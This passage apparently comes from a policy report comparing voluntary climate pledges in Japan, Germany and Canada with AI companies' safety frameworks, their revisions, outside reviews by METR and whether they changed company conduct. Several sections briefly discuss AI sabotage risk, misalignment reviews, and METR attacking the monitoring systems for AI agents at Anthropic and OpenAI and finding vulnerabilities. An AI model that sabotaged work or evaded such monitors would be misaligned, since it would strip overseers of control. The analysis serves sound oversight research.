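The best chance of a compulsory scheme came in September 2009, when the Democratic Party of Japan took power from the Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed for most of the previous 50 years. The new government promised to cut emissions to 25% below 1990 levels by 2020 and to introduce a carbon tax and a national trading scheme. The environment ministry drafted a compulsory limit on companies' total emissions, except for power companies, whose emissions would be limited per unit of electricity. Keidanren replied that Japan needed nothing beyond industry's voluntary actions. The steel federation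 warned that a cap would hurt growth and move production abroad. After these objections, the government extended the power companies' exception to other energy-intensive firms. In December 2010 its advisory committee concluded only that the discussion should continue. A broader climate bill that included the trading scheme also failed in parliament.

The Fukushima accident happened three months after the committee's report, so it does not explain this failure. Iwabuchi gives more weight to the Democratic Party's supporters. The country's main trade union confederation, which backed the party, joined industry in criticising the climate bill. The government did pass a carbon tax, which took effect in October 2012, but set it too low to cut emissions quickly.

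On 1 April 2010, Tokyo's city government launched Japan's first compulsory emissions trading scheme, which the national government had been unable to do. The scheme covered buildings and factories that use energy equivalent to at least 1,500 kilolitres of oil a year. About 17% of the listed companies in the survey by Arimura and colleagues had a site covered by it. Compulsory trading was easier to introduce in Tokyo because most of the city's large emitters are offices and commercial buildings, so the steel and cement industries had less at stake. The city had also required large sites to report their emissions since 2002, and it used those reports to work out each site's starting level.

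National policy changed again in October 2020, when Yoshihide Suga, a Liberal Democratic prime minister, announced that Japan would reach net zero emissions by 2050. Six months later he raised the 2030 target from 26% below 2013 emissions to 46% below. Keidanren welcomed the 2050 goal. Iwabuchi attributes the change to stronger prime ministers, to climate-friendly companies joining advisory councils after the 2015 Paris Agreement, and to traditional industries hoping that climate policy would bring investment.

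According to the *Interim Report* from Japan's economy ministry (METI), the government is to raise 20 trillion yen over ten years to support investment in its "green transformation", or GX. Carbon pricing is the other half of the policy. In 2023 the ministry opened a voluntary emissions trading scheme through a group of companies called the GX League. More than 700 companies joined, and they produced over half of Japan's emissions. In May 2025 parliament passed a law to make trading compulsory, and the new scheme began on 1 April 2026.

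Japan's emissions trading scheme applies to companies that directly emitted an average of at least 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year between fiscal 2023 and 2025. That covers 300–400 companies and almost 60% of national emissions. They receive free allowances, mostly based on an efficiency benchmark for their industry. A company that emits more than its allocation must buy the difference, and can use outside credits for up to 10% of its emissions. The allowance price has a ceiling of 4,300 yen per tonne (under $30) and a floor of 1,700 yen.

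Suppose a company emits a million tonnes and receives allowances for 950,000. At the ceiling price of 4,300 yen per tonne, covering the shortfall costs it at most 215 million yen, or 215 yen for each tonne it emits. If it refuses to comply, it pays a penalty of 1.1 times the ceiling price, or about 237 million yen. The company still saves up to 4,300 yen for each tonne it cuts, but the scheme takes little money from it overall.

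The research group Climate Integrate (2026) objects that the scheme has no cap, and its director, Hirata (2026), argues that free allowances, special treatment for some industries and low prices may leave companies with weak incentives. The International Carbon Action Partnership, a forum of governments with carbon markets, writes in *Japan transitions its GX-ETS to the mandatory phase* that there will be a fixed limit, equal to the sum of the allowances individual companies receive. Both descriptions are fair, because the government starts with each industry's benchmark and adds up the results instead of setting a national limit and dividing it. Keidanren built its overall goal from its members' targets in much the same way in 1997.

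As of late 2026, the scheme is in force but has not yet required any company to buy an allowance. Eco-Business' *Japan sets 2026 price band for carbon market* explains that fiscal 2026 is for measurement and reporting, and that allowance trading starts in autumn 2027. ICAP expected the government to publish companies' allocations in autumn 2026 or later. In October, Nakamura and Honda (2026) were still advising readers of the business magazine *Toyo Keizai* on how to prepare. Keidanren's own plan continues alongside the law.

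### Which triggers mattered?

Canada is a useful fourth case because its voluntary programmes clearly failed to bring emissions down. In a 2006 review cited by the IPCC, Mark Jaccard and colleagues found that emissions had grown by 25% over 15 years of such programmes. Emissions might have risen even faster without the programmes, so the growth does not measure their effect. It did put Canada far above its Kyoto limit, which required a 6% cut. Even so, Canada left the Kyoto Protocol in 2011 and passed a national carbon-pricing law only in 2018, three years after a change of government.

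| Possible trigger | EU emissions trading (Germany) | EU car rules | Japan's 2025 law | Canada's 2018 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed target | No | Yes, the main trigger | No | Emissions rose, but no law followed for years |
| International obligation | Yes, the main trigger | In the background | Partly, through the Paris Agreement | Not enough by itself |
| Change of government | No | No | No; the 2009 change led to a failed attempt | Probably the main trigger |
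| Trade pressure | No clear sign | No clear sign | Plausible | No clear sign |
| Industry's wish for uniform rules | No, German industry opposed them | Only over the details | Among some companies | Unclear |

A missed target led to law where the miss was easy to see. The car makers had a single numerical target with a deadline, and the Commission had said in advance what it would do if they missed it. German and Japanese industry had many targets, mostly ratios, and met most of them. A government can't judge whether it needs a law by whether industry meets modest targets.

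International obligations mattered most when somebody could enforce them. Germany, Japan and Canada all had emissions limits under the Kyoto Protocol, but Germany also belonged to the EU, which could pass a binding law even if Germany objected. Watanabe predicted in March 2005 that Japan would find emissions trading much harder to introduce because it faced no regional pressure of this kind. Japan's compulsory scheme started 21 years after Europe's.

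In Japan, a change of government was neither necessary nor sufficient for binding rules. The party that came to power promising a compulsory scheme failed to pass one, and the party traditionally closest to industry later did. By then the government was also offering industry money.

Trade pressure may also have pushed Japan toward binding rules. In January 2026 the EU began to impose a carbon charge on imports of steel, cement and some other goods, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. This gives Japan a reason to collect the money itself. But METI presents the scheme as a way to combine carbon neutrality with economic growth, and a price ceiling under $30 would offset only part of a charge based on European prices. Companies were also exposed to foreign carbon rules before the charge began. Nearly 38% of those that answered Arimura and colleagues' survey already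 exported to places with trading schemes, though these had no border charge at the time.

Some Japanese companies wanted stricter common rules. In 2024 the Japan Climate Leaders' Partnership, a business group, asked for a cap on total allowances, while the Japan Climate Initiative, a wider coalition, asked for a carbon price of about $130 per tonne by 2030. InfluenceMap's *Turning Point for Japan on Climate* (2024) reports that companies in the two groups make up 35% of the value of Japan's main share index. The final price ceiling is less than a quarter of what the Initiative asked for, so the groups had limited influence on the details.

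### Do voluntary plans hold back the law?

Kiko Network accused Keidanren of using its voluntary plan to oppose a carbon tax and emissions trading. Using voluntary action to delay, weaken or avoid binding rules is called forestalling. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett developed the best-known theory of it in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, a firm tries to make campaigning for a law not worth the public's effort, rather than bargaining with a regulator as in the threat model.

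Suppose a law would be worth 50 to a group of citizens, but campaigning for it would cost them 20. If firms take no voluntary action, the citizens campaign and end up with 30. If firms volunteer measures worth 35 to the citizens, a campaign would gain them only another 15 and still cost 20, so they don't campaign. The citizens end up with 35 instead of 30, and the firms avoid the more expensive law.

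Forestalling can therefore benefit everyone under conditions that Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out, but the citizens must know what the voluntary measures are worth. If they believe the measures are worth 35 when they are worth 5, they still stay at home and lose 25 compared with the law. This mistake is especially likely with climate plans because their baselines are so uncertain.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also tested part of the theory on toxic chemical releases in the United States. Releases fell more where more people belonged to conservation groups, which suggests that firms responded to the threat of regulation. This finding does not show whether the firms' efforts prevented any laws.

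Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested that missing step in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), using survey experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Participants read about an industry, and the researchers varied whether its companies had adopted a voluntary environmental programme. Fairly modest programmes reduced support for stricter government rules in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

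Because respondents were randomly assigned, the survey is good evidence that voluntary programmes can weaken the demand for law. It is weaker evidence of how a parliament would vote, because lobbyists, unions and opponents also influence legislation. The result about full participation is particularly relevant to federation plans, since Keidanren's plan covered most of Japanese industry.

Keidanren's record fits the theory in several places. The government made Keidanren's plan official policy in 2005 and left out the tax and compulsory trading. Keidanren again cited voluntary action as a reason to reject the 2009 proposal. More recently, its methods have changed. InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying, reports that in October 2024 Keidanren appeared to accept emissions trading but warned against strong initial caps. Keidanren's chair had said that the government "almost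 fully adopted" its proposals for the GX policy. A Keidanren director also sat on the METI committee that worked out the details of the trading scheme.

InfluenceMap argues that Keidanren mostly speaks for a few heavy industries that make up less than 15% of the economy. InfluenceMap's judgements reflect its standard for lobbying, which is what climate scientists recommend, but Keidanren's own statements support the main point.

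It is harder to say how long the voluntary plan itself delayed the law. Keidanren had close ties to the economy ministry and the governing party, and it could have argued about jobs and foreign competition without any plan, as the unions did in 2010. Tokyo passed its scheme while the plan was running, and a similar declaration in Germany failed to stop EU emissions trading. The plan probably helped Keidanren most with officials who already wanted to avoid regulation, because it gave them something to adopt instead. The plan seems likely to have delayed the law by some years, but the 21-year gap with Europe is much too large to blame on it alone.

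### Or do they prepare the way for it?

Voluntary plans could also make later laws easier, by helping firms learn to measure emissions and giving governments data. Japan's GX League is the best example. METI is basing its accuracy standards for fuel meters on the League's rules, and it applies the new law to whole companies partly because the League did. Companies also had three years to practise before they faced penalties.

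The older Keidanren plan contributed less because it produced only industry totals, and a trading scheme needs figures for each company. Most of the company figures came from compulsory reporting. METI's list of activities that companies must count comes from the energy conservation act and the climate reporting law, and Arimura (2026) describes the scheme as building on experience with the energy conservation act. Tokyo also relied on compulsory reports.

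In Europe, too, ten years of voluntary plans had not produced the plant-by-plant emissions records that one might expect. For *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2025) had trouble finding accurate data from before EU emissions trading, because most countries had not collected it until the law required them to. The German government did, however, use the targets from the German declaration to allocate allowances.

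### What emissions trading achieved

Emissions from the plants in the EU system fell by about 47% between 2005 and 2023, according to DIHK. As with the voluntary plans, this figure also includes the effects of other changes, from the financial crisis to the growth of wind power. Colmer and colleagues tried to isolate the system's effect by comparing French manufacturers inside it with similar ones outside it.

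The EU rules made this possible because they apply only to installations that meet certain criteria, such as size, so one firm can be regulated while an otherwise similar firm is not. Colmer and colleagues calculated each firm's emissions from records of its fuel use, which France had collected since before the system began. They matched each regulated firm with comparable unregulated ones and measured how the gap between them changed. The two groups' trends did not differ significantly before 2001, when the design of the system became fairly clear, or from 2001 to 2005.

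After 2005, regulated firms began to emit less than the comparison implied, by 14% in 2005–2007 and 16% in 2008–2012. They had no detectable loss of output or jobs. They also did not appear to import more of their carbon-intensive materials, which suggests they had not just moved the emissions elsewhere. The effect accounts for less than half (28–47%) of the total fall in French industrial emissions over the period.

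This effect is larger than the roughly 5% that Morgenstern and Pizer considered typical of voluntary energy and climate programmes. It is also surprising, because allowances were free and their price fell from $37 to less than $1 during the first phase. Colmer and colleagues suggest that some firms had overlooked energy savings that were already worth making, and that the new system prompted them to invest. Firms that were unproductive or used a lot of energy, and so seemed likely to have overlooked such savings, made larger cuts and also grew more. In France, at least, many firms seem not to have made these savings until they had to account for every tonne they emitted, although defenders of Keidanren's plan claim that voluntary action also prompts firms to notice them.

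The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier draft, listed as Colmer and colleagues' 2022 discussion paper, put it at 8–12%. The studies of other countries that Colmer and colleagues review found emissions cuts in Norway but not in Lithuania, and mixed results in Britain. For Germany, a 2021 study by Andreas Gerster and colleagues found no reduction in manufacturers' emissions. The best estimate of what binding rules achieved comes from France, so it may not apply to Germany, whose voluntary declaration those rules overrode.

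## How do AI companies set and check their own safety commitments?

Each AI company chooses which dangers to watch for, which tests to run and how to respond to the results, and it can later change all of these choices. Because most AI thresholds are described in words, the company also has to judge whether a model has reached one. Japanese industry associations had similar freedom over their climate targets, though Keidanren and the government reviewed their figures every year.

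### Who decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, is among the most detailed frameworks and has four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the second if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to design a new type of weapon in either category. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers models that automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

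For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. These can differ widely. At the second threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models well enough to stop even well-resourced attackers, but its own plan is to extend its existing protections to more uses and send policymakers recommendations for detecting such threats early.

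Anthropic's staff assess these risks in a report every three to six months. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development should continue. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who can appoint directors. Their decision needs approval from the board and the trust only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies already create. The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

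The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels of danger, "High" and "Critical", in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. An internal safety group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels" and leaves approval to internal councils.

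Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, published a much weaker framework in February 2025, with no threshold for catastrophic abilities. Cohere considers a model ready to launch when tests show that it is not significantly worse than earlier Cohere models. A new model could therefore be far more capable of harm and still pass if it behaves as well as the last one on the chosen tests.

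| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Cohere (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Four, mostly in words | "High" and "Critical" in three areas | Critical levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment | None for catastrophic abilities |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or delegate | Internal councils | Few details |
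| If safeguards are not ready | Delay, but only in certain competitive situations | No release at "High", no further development at "Critical" | No release until a council accepts the safety argument | Not tied to a capability threshold |

None of the four companies gives a regulator or another outside body a vote on its thresholds.

### What happened to the promise to pause

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Under an earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or even store a model only if the model was well below the thresholds for stronger safeguards or those safeguards were already working.

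Anthropic dropped the general promise in its February 2026 rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The policy has an appendix, kept in the July version, of commitments that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will match their precautions, and delay if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try hard to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

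The appendix leaves out the most awkward case, which may also be the most likely. Suppose four companies are level and only one is careless. Anthropic has no lead, so the first commitment does not apply. The second applies only if all competitors are careful, so one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from any duty to delay.

Anthropic defends giving up its stricter promise by arguing that the overall danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, and a promise that a company would break under pressure does little good. But Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise in advance, and it will judge for itself whether the conditions for its new promises hold.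 It says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, and in November 2026 it did pause the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Anthropic also describes its old policy as stricter than it was. The company writes in the 2026 text that it had promised safeguards regardless of what other developers did, but a footnote in the October 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections.

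OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar escape clauses. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's clause is better because outsiders could at least check whether the company had publicly acknowledged the adjustment.

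Rules that measure risk relative to competitors can also weaken safety gradually. If each company may release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, eight releases could more than double the highest risk on the market (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14) without any company breaking the rule.

### Which revisions tightened the commitments?

Anthropic logs its changes, which makes its record easier to follow than most.

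| Date | Change to Anthropic's policy | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research | Tighter |
| October 2024 | Doubles the longest gap between full tests to six months and stops fixing the tests in advance | Looser |
| May 2025 | No longer requires protection against theft by sophisticated insiders at the security level then next in line | Looser |
| February 2026 | Replaces the general promise to pause with conditional ones | Looser |
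| February 2026 | Requires regular public risk reports | Tighter |
| April 2026 | Lets the trust demand an outside review and approve the reviewer | Tighter |
| July 2026 | Requires the company to disclose that it has redacted something | Tighter |
| July 2026 | Guarantees the full risk report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Looser |

Anthropic's policy has become stricter mostly about what the company must disclose and who may see it, and looser mostly about what the company must do to its models. The 2026 policy explains more of the company's reasoning than the 2023 version did, but it gives readers less basis for predicting what the company will do when a model turns out to be dangerous.

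Anthropic loosened some of its rules just as they were about to matter. It removed the insider requirement eight days before it first switched on that level of security. On 10 February 2026 it reported that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed the existing AI research threshold, and two weeks later it published the rewrite. The timing could mean that Anthropic was escaping its own rules or that it discovered their faults only when it tried to apply them. To its credit, Anthropic also published a report in February on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold.

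Anthropic has also admitted to small breaches. The October 2024 entry on its policy updates page lists four shortfalls from the first year (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced some of the tasks specified in the policy without updating the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, and one set was not designed to show the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed both better tracking of compliance and more flexible rules. It then extended the test interval it had missed, on the grounds that a three-month cycle forced staff to choose frequent tests over good ones. That reason is plausible, but Keidanren's evaluation committee had warned its associations against making this kind of revision too easily.

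OpenAI's changes are mixed. Under its trial framework of December 2023, it could release only models it scored as "medium" risk or lower with safeguards in place. Since April 2025 it has been able to release a model with "High" capabilities if it judges that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It still promises to halt development at "Critical" until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it stopped tracking persuasion as a category and added the clause about rivals. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind promised to pause development or deployment, or else tighten its tests, if safeguards were not ready. Its September 2025 version added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of its models.

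### A threshold that contains a baseline

Anthropic wrote or rewrote its threshold for AI research five times between October 2024 and July 2026. The threshold is difficult to set because it depends on how fast AI would progress without help from AI, a kind of problem that climate economists would recognise.

A company meets the current threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one. If better methods and more computing power together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

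To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as "normal" in two senses. It must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI helped much. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI tools bring it back up to the old rate. AI has then doubled the rate, but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic settled this point in July 2026, explaining that it wants to catch runaway acceleration and that a steady trend would be more likely to continue than to speed up. That purpose is reasonable, though requiring both also makes the threshold harder to reach.

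### How much do the frameworks commit companies to?

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company, they recorded a score, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement on every criterion. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

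They also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion.

| Dimension | Median score | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt practices from other industries without any new science. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and most did not mention an executive dedicated to risk. The combined score is lowest for analysis. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept, usually because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them.

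The vagueness matters more than the scores. Many companies write that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate". A company that says it "may consider" pausing keeps its word whether or not it pauses. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often can't predict what a company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its promises. A German cement maker's pledge may have been undemanding, but an outsider with the fuel figures could check it.

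The percentages deserve some caution. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who is also an author of the study, and other experts might weight the criteria differently. Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored whether a commitment appears on paper, so a careless company with a thorough document would outscore a careful one with a thin document. Their study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety framework, which added reporting but removed the general promise to pause.

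### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers before release, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether the companies kept these commitments. It turns the wording into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and answers them using evidence each company had published by the end of 2024.

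OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30), and Apple lowest, with 13% (4 of 30). The average was 53%. In six of the eight areas, at least one company got full marks, so most of the commitments were achievable.

The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. With three indicators per company, that average means that the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) met eight of their fifteen indicators between them.

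A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The commitment also fit some signatories poorly because they mostly did not develop models. The 17% may therefore reflect how much companies disclose more than how well they secure their weights. Outsiders can't easily distinguish the two, and Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor compliance.

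The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, and early signatories generally did better than late ones. Early joiners also did better in Climate Challenge, the American electricity industry's programme. In both cases, the early joiners may have been firms that were already doing more. Wang and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly so that readers can see whether the commitment changed anything.

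### What outside reviewers get to see

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has become the main outside reviewer of Anthropic's safety reports. METR's *Updates* lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They found new vulnerabilities both times. For its first report on risks across the industry, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR published.

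Anthropic's own rules require an outside review only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic can choose to commission other reviews, and its trust can ask for them. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

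METR (2026) used this freedom in May 2026, when it concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, which METR considered weak evidence of overall risk because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. In October, METR did a lighter review of the risk of sabotage by AI. It worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

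METR's next project was much more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work.

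METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Using an index that combines many tests, METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models in the analysis lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would probably satisfy the part of the threshold about causes. But the confidence interval is too wide to show whether the pace of progress has doubled.

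METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check METR's reasoning. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers. That explanation is credible, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help anyone trying to do the same. But competitors would also value it for ordinary commercial reasons, and the public can't tell which concern motivated a particular redaction. METR could still reveal that the redactions existed, describe most of them in general terms and state its main conclusions freely. That is more than an outsider could learn about a single Japanese factory under Keidanren's plan.

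The same access revealed a difference between two versions of one report. In the version published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. In the private version, quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain and admitted it seemed plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. That is less than two, but most readers of the public version would not guess that the number was so close.

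METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the published evidence differently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (6 November 2026), she wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

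### Anthropic declares its threshold met

Four days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

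A company that waits for test scores to show faster research will act late, because the scores come only after the research has produced a model. Acting on expectations avoids that delay, but forecasts are even harder to check than measurements. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not discuss.

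It is also unclear which duties now apply. Anthropic's rules on outside reviews and its main commitments about competitors depend on whether a model is "highly capable", which Anthropic defines as crossing this threshold. Yet the day before the declaration, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed it. On a literal reading, the company has met the threshold but none of its released models has, so the strictest rules may not apply yet. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications.

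Anthropic's plans for this stage are more concrete. They include recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for signs of sabotage by people or models. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research, and wants its own testers to become better at defeating its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company reached this last goal for its biological weapons safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal, chose the comparison and judged the result itself, much as a Japanese association did with its target.

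### Objections from inside

Employees can see things a visiting reviewer may miss, such as whether a safety report ever changes a decision. Anthropic gives its staff several ways to report breaches of its policy, one of which bypasses the Responsible Scaling Officer, and promises that no contract will stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

One such objection, at OpenAI, became public in the autumn of 2026. Digital Market Reports wrote in October that David Robinson, who had led the writing of the company's safety reports, had resigned and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. It had shelved a model the month before. Robinson's criticism is one person's judgement, but he knew how the reports were made, and OpenAI replied to it only in general terms.

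## Have AI safety frameworks changed what companies do?

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have added safeguards, slowed training and, in one case, cancelled the release of a new model. Their frameworks called for some of these steps. It is harder to tell whether the companies would have taken them without the frameworks. Economists faced the same problem with the voluntary climate plans of Keidanren's associations and Germany's cement makers.

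### What a company would do without a framework

Business as usual for AI safety means the testing and safeguards that a company would adopt even without a safety framework, to satisfy customers, limit liability, protect its reputation and obey existing law. For example, a bank will not buy a model that leaks its records, and a company whose model helps a terrorist can expect lawsuits.

AI companies sometimes took substantial precautions before the first framework appeared in September 2023. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for almost nine months because it feared misuse. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after more than 50 outside experts had helped look for dangers. A delay or an outside test therefore does not by itself show that a framework works.

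Three questions can help show whether safety frameworks have changed what companies do. Did a company's conduct change when its framework took effect, or when a model reached one of the framework's thresholds? Do companies with frameworks act differently from similar companies without them? Has a framework ever imposed a burden that the company would otherwise have avoided?

The cost test is the most convincing of these and the hardest to apply. Suppose delaying a launch by a month costs a company $50 million in sales. If launching on time would cost it an expected $60 million in lawsuits and lost customers, it will delay with or without a framework. If the expected damage is only $30 million, a company that cares about profit will launch unless something else, such as a framework, stops it. An outsider who sees the delay and the $50 million loss can't tell which case it is.

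| Decision | Did the framework call for it? | Main known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds safeguards to Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes | Extra computing and some refused requests |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra, August 2026 | Yes | Several weeks' delay and some wrongly blocked tasks |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Apparently not | A cancelled launch |
| Anthropic delays training and pauses releases, November 2026 | Apparently not | At least six weeks and some postponed launches |

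### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied its stronger safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Its policy at the time required the safeguards in that case, even though the company had not established that the model had this ability. Anthropic added filters that block weapons-related conversations. It also limited how fast data can leave its systems, which makes the model's weights harder to steal.

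In January 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that a test version of the filters increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7% and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. The version used for Opus 4 may have increased both by less.

On the same day, Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, without the stronger safeguards because it judged that Sonnet was below the threshold. The two models had the same maker and many of the same customers, so a general concern for reputation or liability cannot easily explain why only one got the extra protection. The framework's rule explains the difference well, but so does ordinary caution, since a company with no written threshold might also have protected only its most capable model.

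Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several other companies also released models with additional safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Similar frameworks could have produced this pattern, but so could fear of the same disaster.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic also dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from its requirement, which made the requirement easier to meet. The framework probably determined when the safeguards started and which model got them, but the company kept some control over how demanding they would be.

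### OpenAI slows Astra

The best evidence that a framework affected a company's behaviour comes from Astra, a model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unfinished model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI defines this as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's earlier models had reached at most "High".

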